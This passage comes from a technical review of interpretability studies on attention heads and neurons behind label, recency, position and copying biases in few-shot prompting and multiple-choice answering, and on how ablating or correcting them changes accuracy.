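Zhou and colleagues used Llama-2, which was an old model by 2026, and the even older GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested UniBias on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024), Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B (both 2025), as a baseline for their own rival method. They used three multiple-choice benchmarks and four that ask the model to pick the better of two answers, whereas the original experiments used few-shot classification. They also tested PriDe, which estimates the model's preference for each option letter and removes it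 from the final probabilities. The table gives average changes in accuracy, calculated from their results.

| Model | Benchmarks improved by UniBias | Average change with UniBias (points) | Average change with PriDe (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7 of 7 | +10.0 | +8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 of 7 | −1.4 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 of 7 | +1.8 | +2.2 |

The large gains carried over to the newer Llama model but not to Qwen3-8B, which lost 12.7 points on RewardBench, one of the tests with two answers. Correcting the final probabilities worked nearly as well as UniBias on Llama and better on both Qwen models. There is little sign in these tests that removing components helps more than correcting the probabilities.

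Zheng and colleagues asked every question with the options in all possible orders, so each letter was the right answer equally often. A constant preference for one letter could therefore only do harm, and the test favours any method that removes such a preference. They also measured consistency, which for two options is how often the model picks the same answer in both orders. On MT-Bench, UniBias raised Llama's accuracy from 59.6% to 68.5% and its consistency from 25.2% to 59.4%, as expected if it removed a bias.

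On JudgeBench, by contrast, Llama's accuracy rose from 35.0% to 50.2%, but its consistency fell from 34.8% to 23.0%. A model that picks the same letter in both orders is right exactly once, which gives 50% accuracy. The apparent improvement therefore came mostly from replacing answers that were wrong in both orders with answers that followed the letter or the position. Qwen3-8B changed similarly, with accuracy rising from 43.9% to 52.2% and consistency falling from 45.5% to 26.1%. Because A always labelled the first option, these tests can't separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the position.

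## Heads that favour a position in the prompt

If a model keeps answering "positive" in few-shot classification and the last demonstration is positive, the model may favour either the label itself or whichever label comes last. Multiple-choice questions raise the same ambiguity, because a model that keeps choosing A may favour either the letter or the first option.

Recency bias is a preference for the label of the last demonstration. Option-position bias is a preference for the option at a certain place in a list, often the first. Attention heads are a natural source of both, because a token's position affects how much attention it gets.

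### One wrong answer, two possible biases

The prompt below ends with a positive demonstration, but the review to be classified is negative.

```
Review: I checked my watch every ten minutes.
Do you think the review is positive or negative? negative
Review: Her best performance in years.
Do you think the review is positive or negative? positive
Review: The jokes are old and the ending drags.
Do you think the review is positive or negative?
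```

Suppose that without a certain head the margin is −0.5 and the model answers correctly. The head adds 0.8, which makes the margin +0.3 and the answer wrong. It might always favour "positive" (a label bias), or it might favour the label of the last demonstration (a recency bias). Swapping the two demonstrations distinguishes these cases. With a label bias, the head still adds 0.8 and the answer stays wrong, whereas with a recency bias it now subtracts 0.8, which makes the margin −1.3 and the answer right.

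More generally, let $t$ be the evidence from the review, $b$ the push towards "positive" and $r$ the push towards the last label. The margins in the two orders are

$$M_{\text{positive last}} = t + b + r, \qquad M_{\text{negative last}} = t + b - r.$$

Half of their difference is $r$, and half of their sum is $t+b$. Averaging $t+b$ over a balanced set of reviews on which $t$ averages zero gives $b$. These calculations assume that swapping the demonstrations doesn't change $t$, which is only roughly true, because how the model processes each demonstration depends on the text before it.

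Accuracy is a poor substitute for these margins. In the earlier example with average margins of ±1.2, a recency push of 0.8 on its own gives 81.6% accuracy in both orders, because it lowers accuracy on negative reviews in one order and on positive reviews by the same amount in the other. Adding a label push of 0.8 towards "positive" makes accuracy 67.1% with the positive demonstration last and 88.5% with the negative one last. Removing the recency head then gives 81.6% in both orders, so an experimenter would find a gain of 14.5 points using only the first order, or a loss of 6.9 using only the second. The average over both orders is a gain of 3.8 points.

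With a fixed prompt, a recency push is the same for every input, so the UniBias criteria can't distinguish it from a label bias. Calibration can remove it too if the experimenter estimates a new constant for each order of the demonstrations, but no single constant works if every question has its own demonstrations. Mean ablation removes a recency push only if the average covers prompts that end with different labels.

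### Places and letters in multiple choice

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small open model. The model was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the correct option was "heat". It answered A in all four orderings of the options that were tried, so it was right only when "heat" came first. In the other three orderings, "heat" got 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and option A got the rest. Lowering A's logit by about 0.25 would have corrected two of the errors, and lowering it by about 0.76 would have corrected all three. A head that raises A's logit by a modest amount could therefore be responsible for these errors.

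Here too, the options move but the letters stay in place. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own similar design. To separate a preference for a position from a preference for a letter, the experimenter also has to move the letters, for instance by labelling the options from D to A.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) used reversed labels of this kind with long lists of options. The models still favoured early positions on both datasets tested, so the order of the options mattered more than their labels. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that both position and letter had an effect on legal questions, but that position had the larger one. Earlier work had attributed the bias mainly to the letters, so which matters more probably depends on the model and the task.

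Some models favour the second option over the first. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined three models that compare two answers, and counted the cases in which swapping the answers revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second answer in 273 of 329 such cases and the first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second in 794 of 908 and the first in 1, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured the second in 68 of 142 and the first in 38. The remaining cases followed neither pattern.

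Position bias also depends on model size. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found it generally worse in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and nearly absent when models wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Demonstrations did not remove the bias, and spreading the right answers in them evenly over the option letters sometimes made it worse in models with under a trillion parameters. Most experiments on individual heads use small models that answer immediately, where position bias should be easiest to find.

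### Two heads in Llama-2-7B

Zhou and colleagues compared two heads in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. They measured each head's attention to the label words of two SST-2 demonstrations in the prompt, one positive and one negative. They tested 20 positive and 20 negative reviews, with the demonstrations in both orders.

Head 29 gave much more attention to the last demonstration's label, regardless of the review or which label came last. Its contribution to the label scores also favoured that label. Head 19 divided its attention about evenly on average, but usually gave more to the demonstration whose label matched the review. Choosing the label that this head attended to more would classify 35 of the 40 reviews correctly.

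Head 19 is very unlikely to have done this by luck. A head that guesses would get at least 35 of the 40 reviews right with a probability of about 0.0000007, and the chance that any of the model's 1,024 heads would do so by guessing is below 0.1%. But 40 reviews is a small sample, so the 95% interval for the head's accuracy is wide, from about 74% to 95%. The full model scored 87.2% on SST-2 in the main experiments, so there is no evidence that head 19 is better than the full model.

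A comparison of two heads also can't show how many heads have a recency bias, or how much they affect the answers. Zhou and colleagues raised average accuracy by removing eight heads together, including head 29, but did not report the effect of removing it alone, so its share of the gain is unknown. The prompt also had only two demonstrations, so the last one made up half of it, and the head might behave differently with twelve.

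To study option-position bias, Zhou and colleagues used 48 four-option questions from ARC, 12 for each right answer, without demonstrations. One head favoured the first option regardless of which answer was right, even after they reordered the options. Llama-2-7B was also separately biased towards the letter A, and the two biases add up in the usual format, where A comes first. The 48 questions are enough to show that such a head exists, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy would change without it.

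### Taking position out of the attention weights

Removing a head is a crude way to correct recency bias if the head also finds the right demonstrations. In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) tried to keep the heads and remove only the effect of position on their attention.

One study tested Llama-7B and GPT-J on five classification datasets, with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar". Each prompt had two demonstrations of one class followed by two of the other. In each model, 12 heads had a large effect on the answer, six promoting "foo" and six promoting "bar". Zeroing the six heads that promoted the correct label reduced average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. Zeroing the six that promoted the wrong label raised it to about 99.3%.

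Each set of questions had only one right label, so a rise in accuracy on one set does not mean that turning heads off improves accuracy overall. On an equal mix of "foo" and "bar" questions, zeroing Llama's six "bar" heads would reduce accuracy from 87.5% to 67.4%.

Yu and Ananiadou explain these heads through their separate matrices. The value and output matrices carry the label from a label token to the end of the prompt. The query and key matrices determine how much of it gets through, by comparing the new sentence with what each label token has gathered from its demonstration. Both models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

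$$q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j,$$

where the rotation $R_{j-i}$ depends only on the distance. Two demonstrations that match the new sentence equally well can therefore get different scores because one is further away.

When Yu and Ananiadou reversed the order of the demonstrations to put those of the right class first, those demonstrations received less attention. They then removed the position term in the 12 heads, which shifted attention from the later demonstrations towards the earlier ones. They recalculated the heads' outputs and added the corrections directly to the final state, bypassing the later layers.

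They tested this on four orders of the same demonstrations. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the orders, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Llama-7B before | Llama-7B after | GPT-J before | GPT-J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 37 | 31 | 39 | 36 |
| AGNews | 42 | 39 | 27 | 16 |
| Amazon reviews | 26 | 15 | 45 | 42 |
| Hate speech | 22 | 16 | 41 | 40 |
| SST-2 | 30 | 18 | 40 | 35 |

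On average the spread fell by 23.4% in Llama-7B and 10.6% in GPT-J. The spread of the heads' attention fell more, by about 40% and 38% respectively. Yu and Ananiadou attribute the remainder to earlier layers, where position also affects what the last token gathers from each demonstration.

The original spreads are very large partly because of the test design. In the original order, the last two demonstrations always belong to the same class as the new sentence, so recency bias helps on every question, while in the reversed order it always hurts. A mixed set of questions would cancel much of this effect. Yu and Ananiadou report only the spread for this intervention, not the average accuracy, so a smaller spread could come from better results in the bad orders, worse results in the good ones, or both.

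The position a head favours can also depend on the number of demonstrations. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) studied heads that carry a summary of the task to the end of the prompt. With about three demonstrations, these heads mostly attended to recent ones. With more demonstrations, information that the demonstrations had taken in from earlier text shifted attention towards the beginning. A recency correction tuned on short prompts may therefore be too strong for long ones.

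### Heads that hold recency bias back

Some heads counteract recency bias, and removing them can look like an improvement. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied three newer open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, again using arbitrary labels. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety "reader" heads attend to the labels of demonstrations that match the new sentence. Their attention scores for equally good matches rise by 0.5 to 0.85 from the first demonstration to the last, which multiplies the attention weight by 1.6 to 2.3. Another 24 "brake" heads lower the score of whichever label came last.

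Gao and Gao mean-ablated the brakes on prompts they had not used to choose the heads. Their margin is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, so it is positive when the answer is right. With twelve demonstrations, removing the brakes raised the average margin by 1.39, about tripling it, while removing 24 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.22. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

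Without its brakes, Qwen3-4B had a higher average margin but preferred whichever label came last. A higher average margin does not necessarily mean more right answers. Suppose the right label came last in half of the prompts, with a margin of 4.5 in those and −0.4 in the rest. The average would be about 2, close to the value without brakes, yet half of the answers would be wrong. Gao and Gao report the margins but not the accuracy after this ablation, so it is unclear how many answers changed.

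Removing the heads with the recency bias would not solve the problem either, because in this model the same heads find the matching demonstrations. Switching off twenty of them lowered the average margin by 0.74, while switching off random heads hardly changed it.

The order of the demonstrations still matters in the intact model. Permuting them left the average margin unchanged but moved the margin by more than 1 on half of the prompts. Fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations did not strengthen the brakes, as Gao and Gao had expected it would. How training produces these heads is still unknown.

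### Position heads in models that compare answers

The clearest evidence that removing a few heads reduces position bias comes from outside few-shot prompting. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) ranked heads by their effect on position bias in 41 open models that choose the better of two answers, then removed the top ones. This reduced the gap due to position by 33–54%, while removing random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the gap by 51% on others, so selection on a particular set of questions can't explain the effect.

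They also found that a component's direct contribution was a poor guide to how much it mattered. The ranking of components by direct contribution had a correlation of only 0.31 with the ranking by the effect of removing each one. About 82% of the biased effect went through later components. A method that looks only at direct contributions, as UniBias does, may therefore miss many heads that cause position bias.

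A smaller gap doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Mukherjee and Sitaram also cancelled position bias without changing any heads, by averaging the scores from both orders of the answers. Across 50 models, this raised average accuracy on seven of eight benchmarks, and the mean over all eight rose from 57.7% to 62.5%. But on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 45.6%. The models there tended to choose the longer answer, which was usually wrong, and position bias had sometimes led them to choose the other one.

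### Order that the task needs

Removing position-sensitive heads may remove information that a task needs. Even ordinary few-shot classification depends on order within each demonstration, since the model has to connect each label with the sentence just before it. Gao and Gao found about twenty heads in the middle layers that do this by attending from a label back to its sentence. If such a head could no longer use position, it could mix up the classes of neighbouring demonstrations.

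This may explain an apparent conflict between two results on TREC, the question-classification dataset. When Zhou and colleagues removed their eight heads, all in layers 16 to 25, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.6%. *ParallelComp* (2025), a method for compressing long prompts, discarded the tokens associated with recency bias in layers 1 to 8, and performance became exceptionally low. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but nearby text could well be essential in early layers, where the model is still processing each demonstration, and a hindrance in later ones.

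Small models trained on artificial tasks give more direct evidence. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, trained six-layer transformers to classify the distance between two special words. In the model with rotary position encoding, zeroing one particular head in the first layer cut accuracy by about 60%, while zeroing any other head made little difference. The effect was not concentrated in one head when the task only required counting special words anywhere in the text.

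ALiBi, an encoding that reduces attention in proportion to distance, gave the worst results on that counting task. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) reports perfect accuracy with ALiBi on another counting task, where the model counts only within the current cluster of tokens. ALiBi's preference for nearby text suits this task, although it hurts accuracy on the first.

Disrupting these heads should also make models worse at recalling a list in order. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) removed induction heads from language models and found that the models became less likely to continue with the item that came next in the original list. Making these heads attend evenly to the whole text, instead of removing them, had a similar but smaller effect. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) compares removing induction heads with removing random heads on this kind of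 recall, which helps distinguish a loss of order from general damage.

A few-shot version could use demonstrations whose labels change meaning partway through. If "foo" and "bar" swap roles after the sixth of twelve demonstrations, attention spread evenly across all twelve supports the old and new rules equally, and a mild preference for recent demonstrations gives the right answer. Other suitable tasks include continuing a sequence or following the most recent of several conflicting instructions. If removing a head helps on ordinary classification in every order but hurts on these tasks, the head carries information about order that is useful there but irrelevant to the classification.

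## Heads that copy from the demonstrations

A head with a recency bias copies the label of the last demonstration, whether or not that demonstration resembles the new input. Other heads copy the labels of demonstrations that are similar to the input. This often leads the model to the right answer, but it can also make the model repeat a wrong one.

### How a head copies a label

In ordinary text, an induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer. In the sequence "A B … A", the earlier head records at B's position that the preceding token was A. At the second A, the induction head's query matches the keys at positions that follow an A, so B gets most of the attention. The value and output matrices then carry B's identity to the current position and raise B's score as the next token.

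In a few-shot prompt, the token just before each label is usually the same, such as the question mark in "Do you think the review is positive or negative?" A head that matches only this token attends to all the labels about equally. If there are $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative demonstrations, and full attention to a label would raise its score by $v$, the head adds

$$v\,\frac{n_+ - n_-}{n_+ + n_-}$$

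to the margin in favour of "positive". With balanced demonstrations this is zero. Literal copying can make the model answer with one of the label words, but it can't choose between them.

To choose, a head has to match the content, as the heads that Yu and Ananiadou studied do. If labels from the same class as the new review get a share $a_{\text{same}}$ of the head's attention and the other labels get $a_{\text{other}}$, a two-label task gives a push of

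$$v\,(a_{\text{same}} - a_{\text{other}})$$

towards the label that the similar demonstrations carry. With $v = 2$ and attention of 0.4 and 0.1, the push is 0.6. It is equally strong when that label is false.

### When copying is a shortcut

Copying works if similar inputs have the same label and the demonstrations use the labels used for scoring. With arbitrary labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", only the demonstrations show the model which label goes with which input. Copying fails if the demonstrations are mislabelled, if the head matches the input to the wrong ones, or if the right answer doesn't appear in the prompt.

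Whether copying from the demonstrations counts as a shortcut depends on the task being scored. Suppose the demonstrations are "1 + 1 = 3", "4 + 2 = 7" and "5 + 3 = 9", and the prompt ends with "6 + 4 =". The demonstrations follow off-by-one addition, which gives 11, while ordinary addition gives 10. Suppose also that certain heads carry the extra one from the demonstrations to the new sum, and that without them the model answers 10. These heads copy a rule rather than an answer, since 11 appears nowhere in the demonstrations. A scorer who expects 10 will conclude that ablating them removed an error, while one who expects 11 will conclude that it destroyed the model's ability to learn from the prompt.

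### Demonstrations with false labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models demonstrations with consistently wrong labels. They permuted the classes in each prompt, so every sports article might be labelled "business". They still scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would have an accuracy of zero.

The experiments used 14 classification datasets and up to 40 demonstrations. With 40, GPT-J was 28 points less accurate when the labels were permuted than when they were correct. The gap was 15 points with random labels and 12 points when half the labels were wrong. The errors also tended to match the labels in the demonstrations. On tasks with more than two labels, the model was about twice as likely to choose the permuted label as it was without demonstrations.

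Halawi and colleagues then decoded the model's answer from intermediate layers, by applying the final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream early. In the first half of GPT-J, correct and permuted demonstrations led to similar accuracy. After about layer 13, accuracy improved with correct demonstrations and got worse with permuted ones. To find out which components were responsible, they zeroed either the heads or the MLPs in the later layers. These are the average accuracies with and without the late heads:

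| Model | Permuted labels: intact | Permuted labels: no late heads | Correct labels: intact | Correct labels: no late heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 42.0% | 46.1% | 54.2% | 54.1% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 37.4% | 47.6% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 45.2% | 44.4% | 61.7% | 60.9% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the gain in GPT-J is clear, but the small loss in GPT-NeoX could be due to chance. Removing the late MLPs of GPT-J raised its accuracy with permuted labels by only half a point.

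To find individual heads, Halawi and colleagues used a toy dataset in which the model sorts objects into plants, sports and animals. They scored each head by its attention at the end of the prompt, again with wrong labels:

$$\text{PM} = \sum_{\text{same class}} a_i - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}} a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the attention to the label of demonstration $i$ and $L$ is the number of labels. A head that attends equally to all the labels in a balanced prompt scores zero. They took the five heads of GPT-J with the highest scores, about 1% of the total, and zeroed them on the 14 other datasets.

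This closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between correct and permuted demonstrations, while accuracy with correct demonstrations fell by only 1.3 points. If the gap was 28 points, it narrowed by roughly 11, so accuracy with permuted demonstrations must have risen by nearly 10. Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy with false demonstrations and sometimes widened the gap.

The results were weaker for other kinds of false demonstration. When half of the labels were wrong, removing the five heads closed 15% of the gap on average, but widened it on Ethos, a hate-speech dataset, and SICK, an inference dataset. With random labels, removing them closed 31% of the gap. Removing the random heads widened the gap by 17% when half of the labels were wrong and by 19% when the labels were random. Several random sets from the same late layers would have made a stronger comparison.

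Selection on the test questions can't explain the gain, because Halawi and colleagues chose the five heads using a separate dataset. A fixed label bias is also an unlikely cause. For tasks with two labels, they counted an answer as right if the true label's probability was above its median for the dataset being tested. A constant push towards one label moves the probabilities and the median together, so removing it would leave this score unchanged.

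They also measured how the five heads' outputs affect the label scores. On the toy dataset, the heads raised the permuted label's score by an average of 6.5 more than the true label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The five heads therefore both attend to false labels and promote them, as the copying explanation requires.

Halawi and colleagues tested whether the model had simply learned new meanings for the labels, which would make the truth of the original labels irrelevant. They replaced "positive" and "negative" in SST-2 with "A" and "B". With wrong demonstrations, stopping early gave better-than-chance accuracy for the original labels but not for the letters. The early layers apparently encode which reviews count as "positive", and the later layers override this information, which does not exist for the letters.

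### Neurons that favour copied answers

Neurons, like attention heads, can favour copied answers. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) remove neurons, mostly single units inside an MLP. The demonstrations are correct, but the new question has a different answer from any of them. For example, a prompt may give the number of vowels in "dolphin" as 2 and in "beautiful" as 5, then ask about "octopus". If the model answers 2 or 5, it has made what Ali and colleagues call a copying error.

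They generated 400 prompts of this kind, each with two demonstrations, and made sure that the right answer never appeared in the prompt. On 300 of them they scored the neurons by integrated gradients. This method scales a neuron's weights up from zero to their actual value $\hat{w}$ and adds up the effect along the way:

$$\text{IG} = \hat{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,|\Delta(\alpha\hat{w})|}{\partial w}\,d\alpha, \qquad \Delta = P(\text{copied answer}) - P(\text{right answer}).$$

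If only this neuron changes, the integral equals $|\Delta(\hat w)| - |\Delta(0)|$, the amount by which the neuron widens the difference between the two probabilities. Ali and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps. They then rescale each neuron's scores by its own highest and lowest values across the prompts and average the results. A neuron with a tiny but steady effect can therefore rank above one with a large but uneven effect, which makes it less certain that the chosen neurons are the main cause of copying.

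Ali and colleagues used the remaining 100 prompts to choose which layer to prune and whether to remove 1%, 2% or up to 10% of its neurons. They then tested the pruned models on 18 other tasks. The table gives average gains in accuracy with two demonstrations, calculated from their results for four of the models.

| Model | Letters and lists (7 tasks) | Grammar and antonyms (5 tasks) | Factual knowledge (6 tasks) |
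|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | +8.1 points | +13.4 points | +1.8 points |
| Bloom-560M | +4.6 points | +9.8 points | +1.2 points |
| OPT-1.3B | +14.0 points | +9.4 points | +1.2 points |
| OPT-2.7B | +7.1 points | +7.2 points | +1.8 points |

The gains from pruning were largest on tasks where the model has to apply a rule to a new input. For instance, OPT-1.3B's accuracy at converting a letter to lower case rose from 24% to 83%. Recalling a capital city or a currency depends more on whether the model already knows the fact. The gains shrank as the number of demonstrations grew towards 64.

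Pruning random neurons usually changed little, although Ali and colleagues report this control for only three models and two tasks. With one demonstration, OPT-350M converted letters to upper case with 24% accuracy when intact, 51% after targeted pruning and 23% after random pruning. GPT2-Small's accuracy rose from 24% to 53% with targeted pruning, but random pruning also raised it, to 34%, so part of the gain did not depend on which neurons were pruned.

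The count of copying errors also needs careful interpretation, because it includes any wrong answer that matches a label in the prompt. If SST-2 demonstrations include both labels, every error with either label is a copying error by definition. Even in the vowel task, wrong guesses spread evenly across the numbers 1 to 8 would match one of two demonstrations 29% of the time. The observed share of copying errors with two demonstrations was 38% to 78%, so actual copying probably explains some of them, but not all.

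Pruning these neurons slightly improved performance on tests of exact copying, from 0.87 to 0.91 on unstructured text in Llama-7B. If the neurons did the copying, pruning them should have lowered performance. Pruning also slightly increased the measured influence of the main induction heads. The neurons seem more likely to favour answers from the demonstrations in some situations than to carry out copying in general. Ali and colleagues also report gains in Mamba, a type of model that has no attention heads, so attention heads can't be the only cause of copying errors.

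### Recognising the labels and learning the mapping

Copying a label can help a model identify which words are possible answers, and may also help it choose the right one. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) call these two steps task recognition and task learning, and looked for separate heads responsible for each in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*.

Let $a$ be a head's output at the end of the prompt, and let $u_y$ be the row of the output matrix for label $y$. The recognition score is $\lVert Pa \rVert$, where $P$ projects onto the space spanned by the label rows. It is high if the head writes strongly in directions that affect the labels, whichever label it favours. The learning score is

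$$\frac{1}{\lVert Pa \rVert}\;\underset{y' \neq y^*}{\text{average}}\; a\cdot(u_{y^*} - u_{y'}),$$

where $y^*$ is the right label. Apart from normalisation, $a\cdot(u_{y^*} - u_{y'})$ is the head's direct contribution to the margin between the right label and a wrong one. Dividing by the recognition score favours heads that separate the labels over heads that promote them all.

Yang and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on seven classification datasets, with eight demonstrations. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were one of the task's labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of learning heads reduced this share by only about 10% but reduced accuracy by about 30%, so the model still usually answered with a label but chose the wrong one more often.

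They repeated the ablations after corrupting the demonstrations. In one test they scrambled the letters of each demonstration's text, so that "I like it" became something like "tkl iieI". The labels were left intact, but the model could no longer learn from the examples which texts went with which label. Removing the learning heads then made almost no difference. In another test they swapped the labels, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. Removing the learning heads in this test raised accuracy, while removing the recognition heads still brought it close to zero.

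Part of that rise may just be a return to guessing. If swapped labels reduce accuracy on a two-label task to 30%, removing everything that distinguishes the labels will bring it back to 50%. Yang and colleagues show these results mainly as graphs averaged over datasets, which makes it hard to tell whether the models did better than guessing. In the GPT-J experiments, guessing would give an average accuracy of roughly 37% over the 14 datasets. Without late heads, the model reached 47.6%, well above this, so at least on average it recovered some real knowledge.

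Yang and colleagues found that induction heads largely overlap with recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads corresponded to about the top 20% of recognition heads, but only the top 50% of learning heads. Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition heads. This appears to contradict the results on false demonstrations, where copying heads favoured a particular label.

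The difference comes at least partly from how each study defines a copying head. Yang and colleagues add up a head's attention to all the labels in the prompt, while Halawi and colleagues take its attention to labels from the matching class and subtract its attention to the other labels. Suppose that head A gives 0.3 of its attention to labels from the matching class and 0.3 to labels from another class, and head B gives 0.3 to labels from the matching class and none to the rest. Head A scores 0.6 on the first measure but 0 on the second, and head B scores 0.3 on both. The first measure therefore favours heads that carry information about which labels are possible, and the second favours heads that copy a particular label.

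### Tasks that need the copying heads

When the demonstrations are correct and the labels have no meaning of their own, removing copying heads can greatly reduce accuracy. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, used tasks of this kind. Each prompt labels sequences "Foo" if they follow a pattern and "Bar" if they don't, and the model has to label a new one. Three tasks use letter patterns such as X H X H (repetition), V D D D (recursion) and X B V B X (centre-embedding). In two others, the pattern is a pair of words from particular categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal.

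They scored heads on random tokens repeated four times, by how much each head attended to the token that had followed the current one before. They then replaced the outputs of the top 3% with their averages over unrelated text. For comparison, they did the same to random heads from the same layers. In a third condition they left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar ones. These are the accuracies of Llama-3-8B with ten demonstrations:

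| Task | Intact | Induction heads removed | Only the copying attention blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Recursion | 91.5% | 52.9% | 58.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4% | 50.7% | 52.3% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs, set 1 | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, set 2 | 99.4% | 67.2% | 81.1% | 97.7% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the model was left close to chance on the letter tasks. Blocking only the copying attention caused most of the accuracy loss on those tasks and more than half of it on the word-pair tasks, so it is unlikely that the loss came mainly from some other function of the same heads. On the word-pair tasks, Crosbie and Shutova also kept near-duplicates of the new pair out of the demonstrations, so the model had to match categories rather than find a repeated word. On standard language tasks, they report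 that removing induction heads brought few-shot accuracy close to the accuracy without demonstrations.

A different kind of head may cause some of this. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task, such as "give the antonym". To identify function vector heads, they shuffled the labels in the demonstrations, then replaced one head's output with its average over prompts with correct demonstrations. A head scores highly if this restores much of the right answer's probability.

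The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, none of the top 2% of induction heads were also among the top 2% of function vector heads, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But heads' induction and function vector scores were correlated. In most models, the function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score. Removing induction heads could therefore also remove heads that partly represent the task.

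Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot, and more so in larger models. They chose the function vector heads on 26 tasks and tested mean ablation on 19 others, using correct demonstrations.

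This seems to conflict with the large losses that Crosbie and Shutova found, but the tasks were different. A model learns many antonyms in training, so a head that represents the task may be enough. But only the demonstrations show what "Foo" means. Crosbie and Shutova also didn't separate the two kinds of head, so some of the heads they removed may also have represented the task.

The effect of removing a head also depends on how the model was built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard transformer with two that reuse computations. One starts with few layers and duplicates some of them during training, and the other applies the same block of layers more than once. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, removing the heads with the highest induction scores reduced few-shot performance more in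 these two designs than in the standard one. Function vector heads remained important in all three. One model may therefore depend on a kind of head that hardly matters in another.

The looped model also shows how a score for in-context learning can mislead. Its loss fell more between early and late tokens than the standard model's did, yet it predicted tokens worse throughout the text. Its few-shot accuracy on GSM8K was nevertheless higher than the standard model's, though the difference had almost disappeared with eight demonstrations.

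### How the results fit together

A simple model accounts for much of the apparent conflict. Let $e$ be the model's evidence about the class of the new input, with a positive sign when it points to the right class. This evidence can reach the answer through what the label words normally mean, with strength $g$, or through the copying heads, with strength $c$. The margin in favour of the right label is then

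$$M = (g + s\,c)\,e,$$

where $s$ is 1 if the demonstrations have the right labels and −1 if the labels are reversed. With arbitrary labels, $g$ is zero.

Suppose $e$ has the right sign for 80% of inputs and $c$ is larger than $g$. If the ablation removes the copying heads completely, accuracy changes as follows.

| Demonstrations | Intact margin | Intact accuracy | Accuracy without copying heads |
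|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar labels, correct | $(g+c)\,e$ | 80% | 80% |
| Familiar labels, reversed | $(g-c)\,e$ | 20% | 80% |
| Arbitrary labels, consistent | $c\,e$ | 80% | 50% |

With correct and familiar labels, the copying heads increase the margin but don't change its sign, so removing them doesn't reduce accuracy. This could explain why GPT-J lost so little accuracy with correct demonstrations but gained so much with permuted ones. Real changes are smaller than those in the table because a few heads do only part of the copying and don't use exactly the same evidence as the rest of the model.

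Removing the learning heads is different, because Yang and colleagues chose them for their total effect on the margin. Their removal weakens both routes and moves accuracy towards chance from above or below, so it lowers accuracy when the labels are correct and can raise it when they are reversed. In the vowel task, by contrast, the right answer is never in the prompt, so copying a number from the demonstrations is always an error.

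So far this gives little reason to expect a gain in ordinary few-shot classification with correct demonstrations. Pruning the neurons that Ali and colleagues identified raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B on SST-2 from 87.3% to 89.8% with two demonstrations, but only from 92.0% to 92.2% with four. A larger gain is possible if the heads match the wrong features. Suppose the model must classify the positive review "The plot is thin, but I left smiling" after seeing the negative demonstration "The script sinks a promising idea". A head that matches reviews by subject might copy "negative" because both are about the writing, even though the demonstrations and the scorer use the right labels. To show that this explains a gain, an experimenter would have to find that, for most of the corrected answers, the head had attended to a similar-looking demonstration with a different label.

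### Heads that push against the right answer

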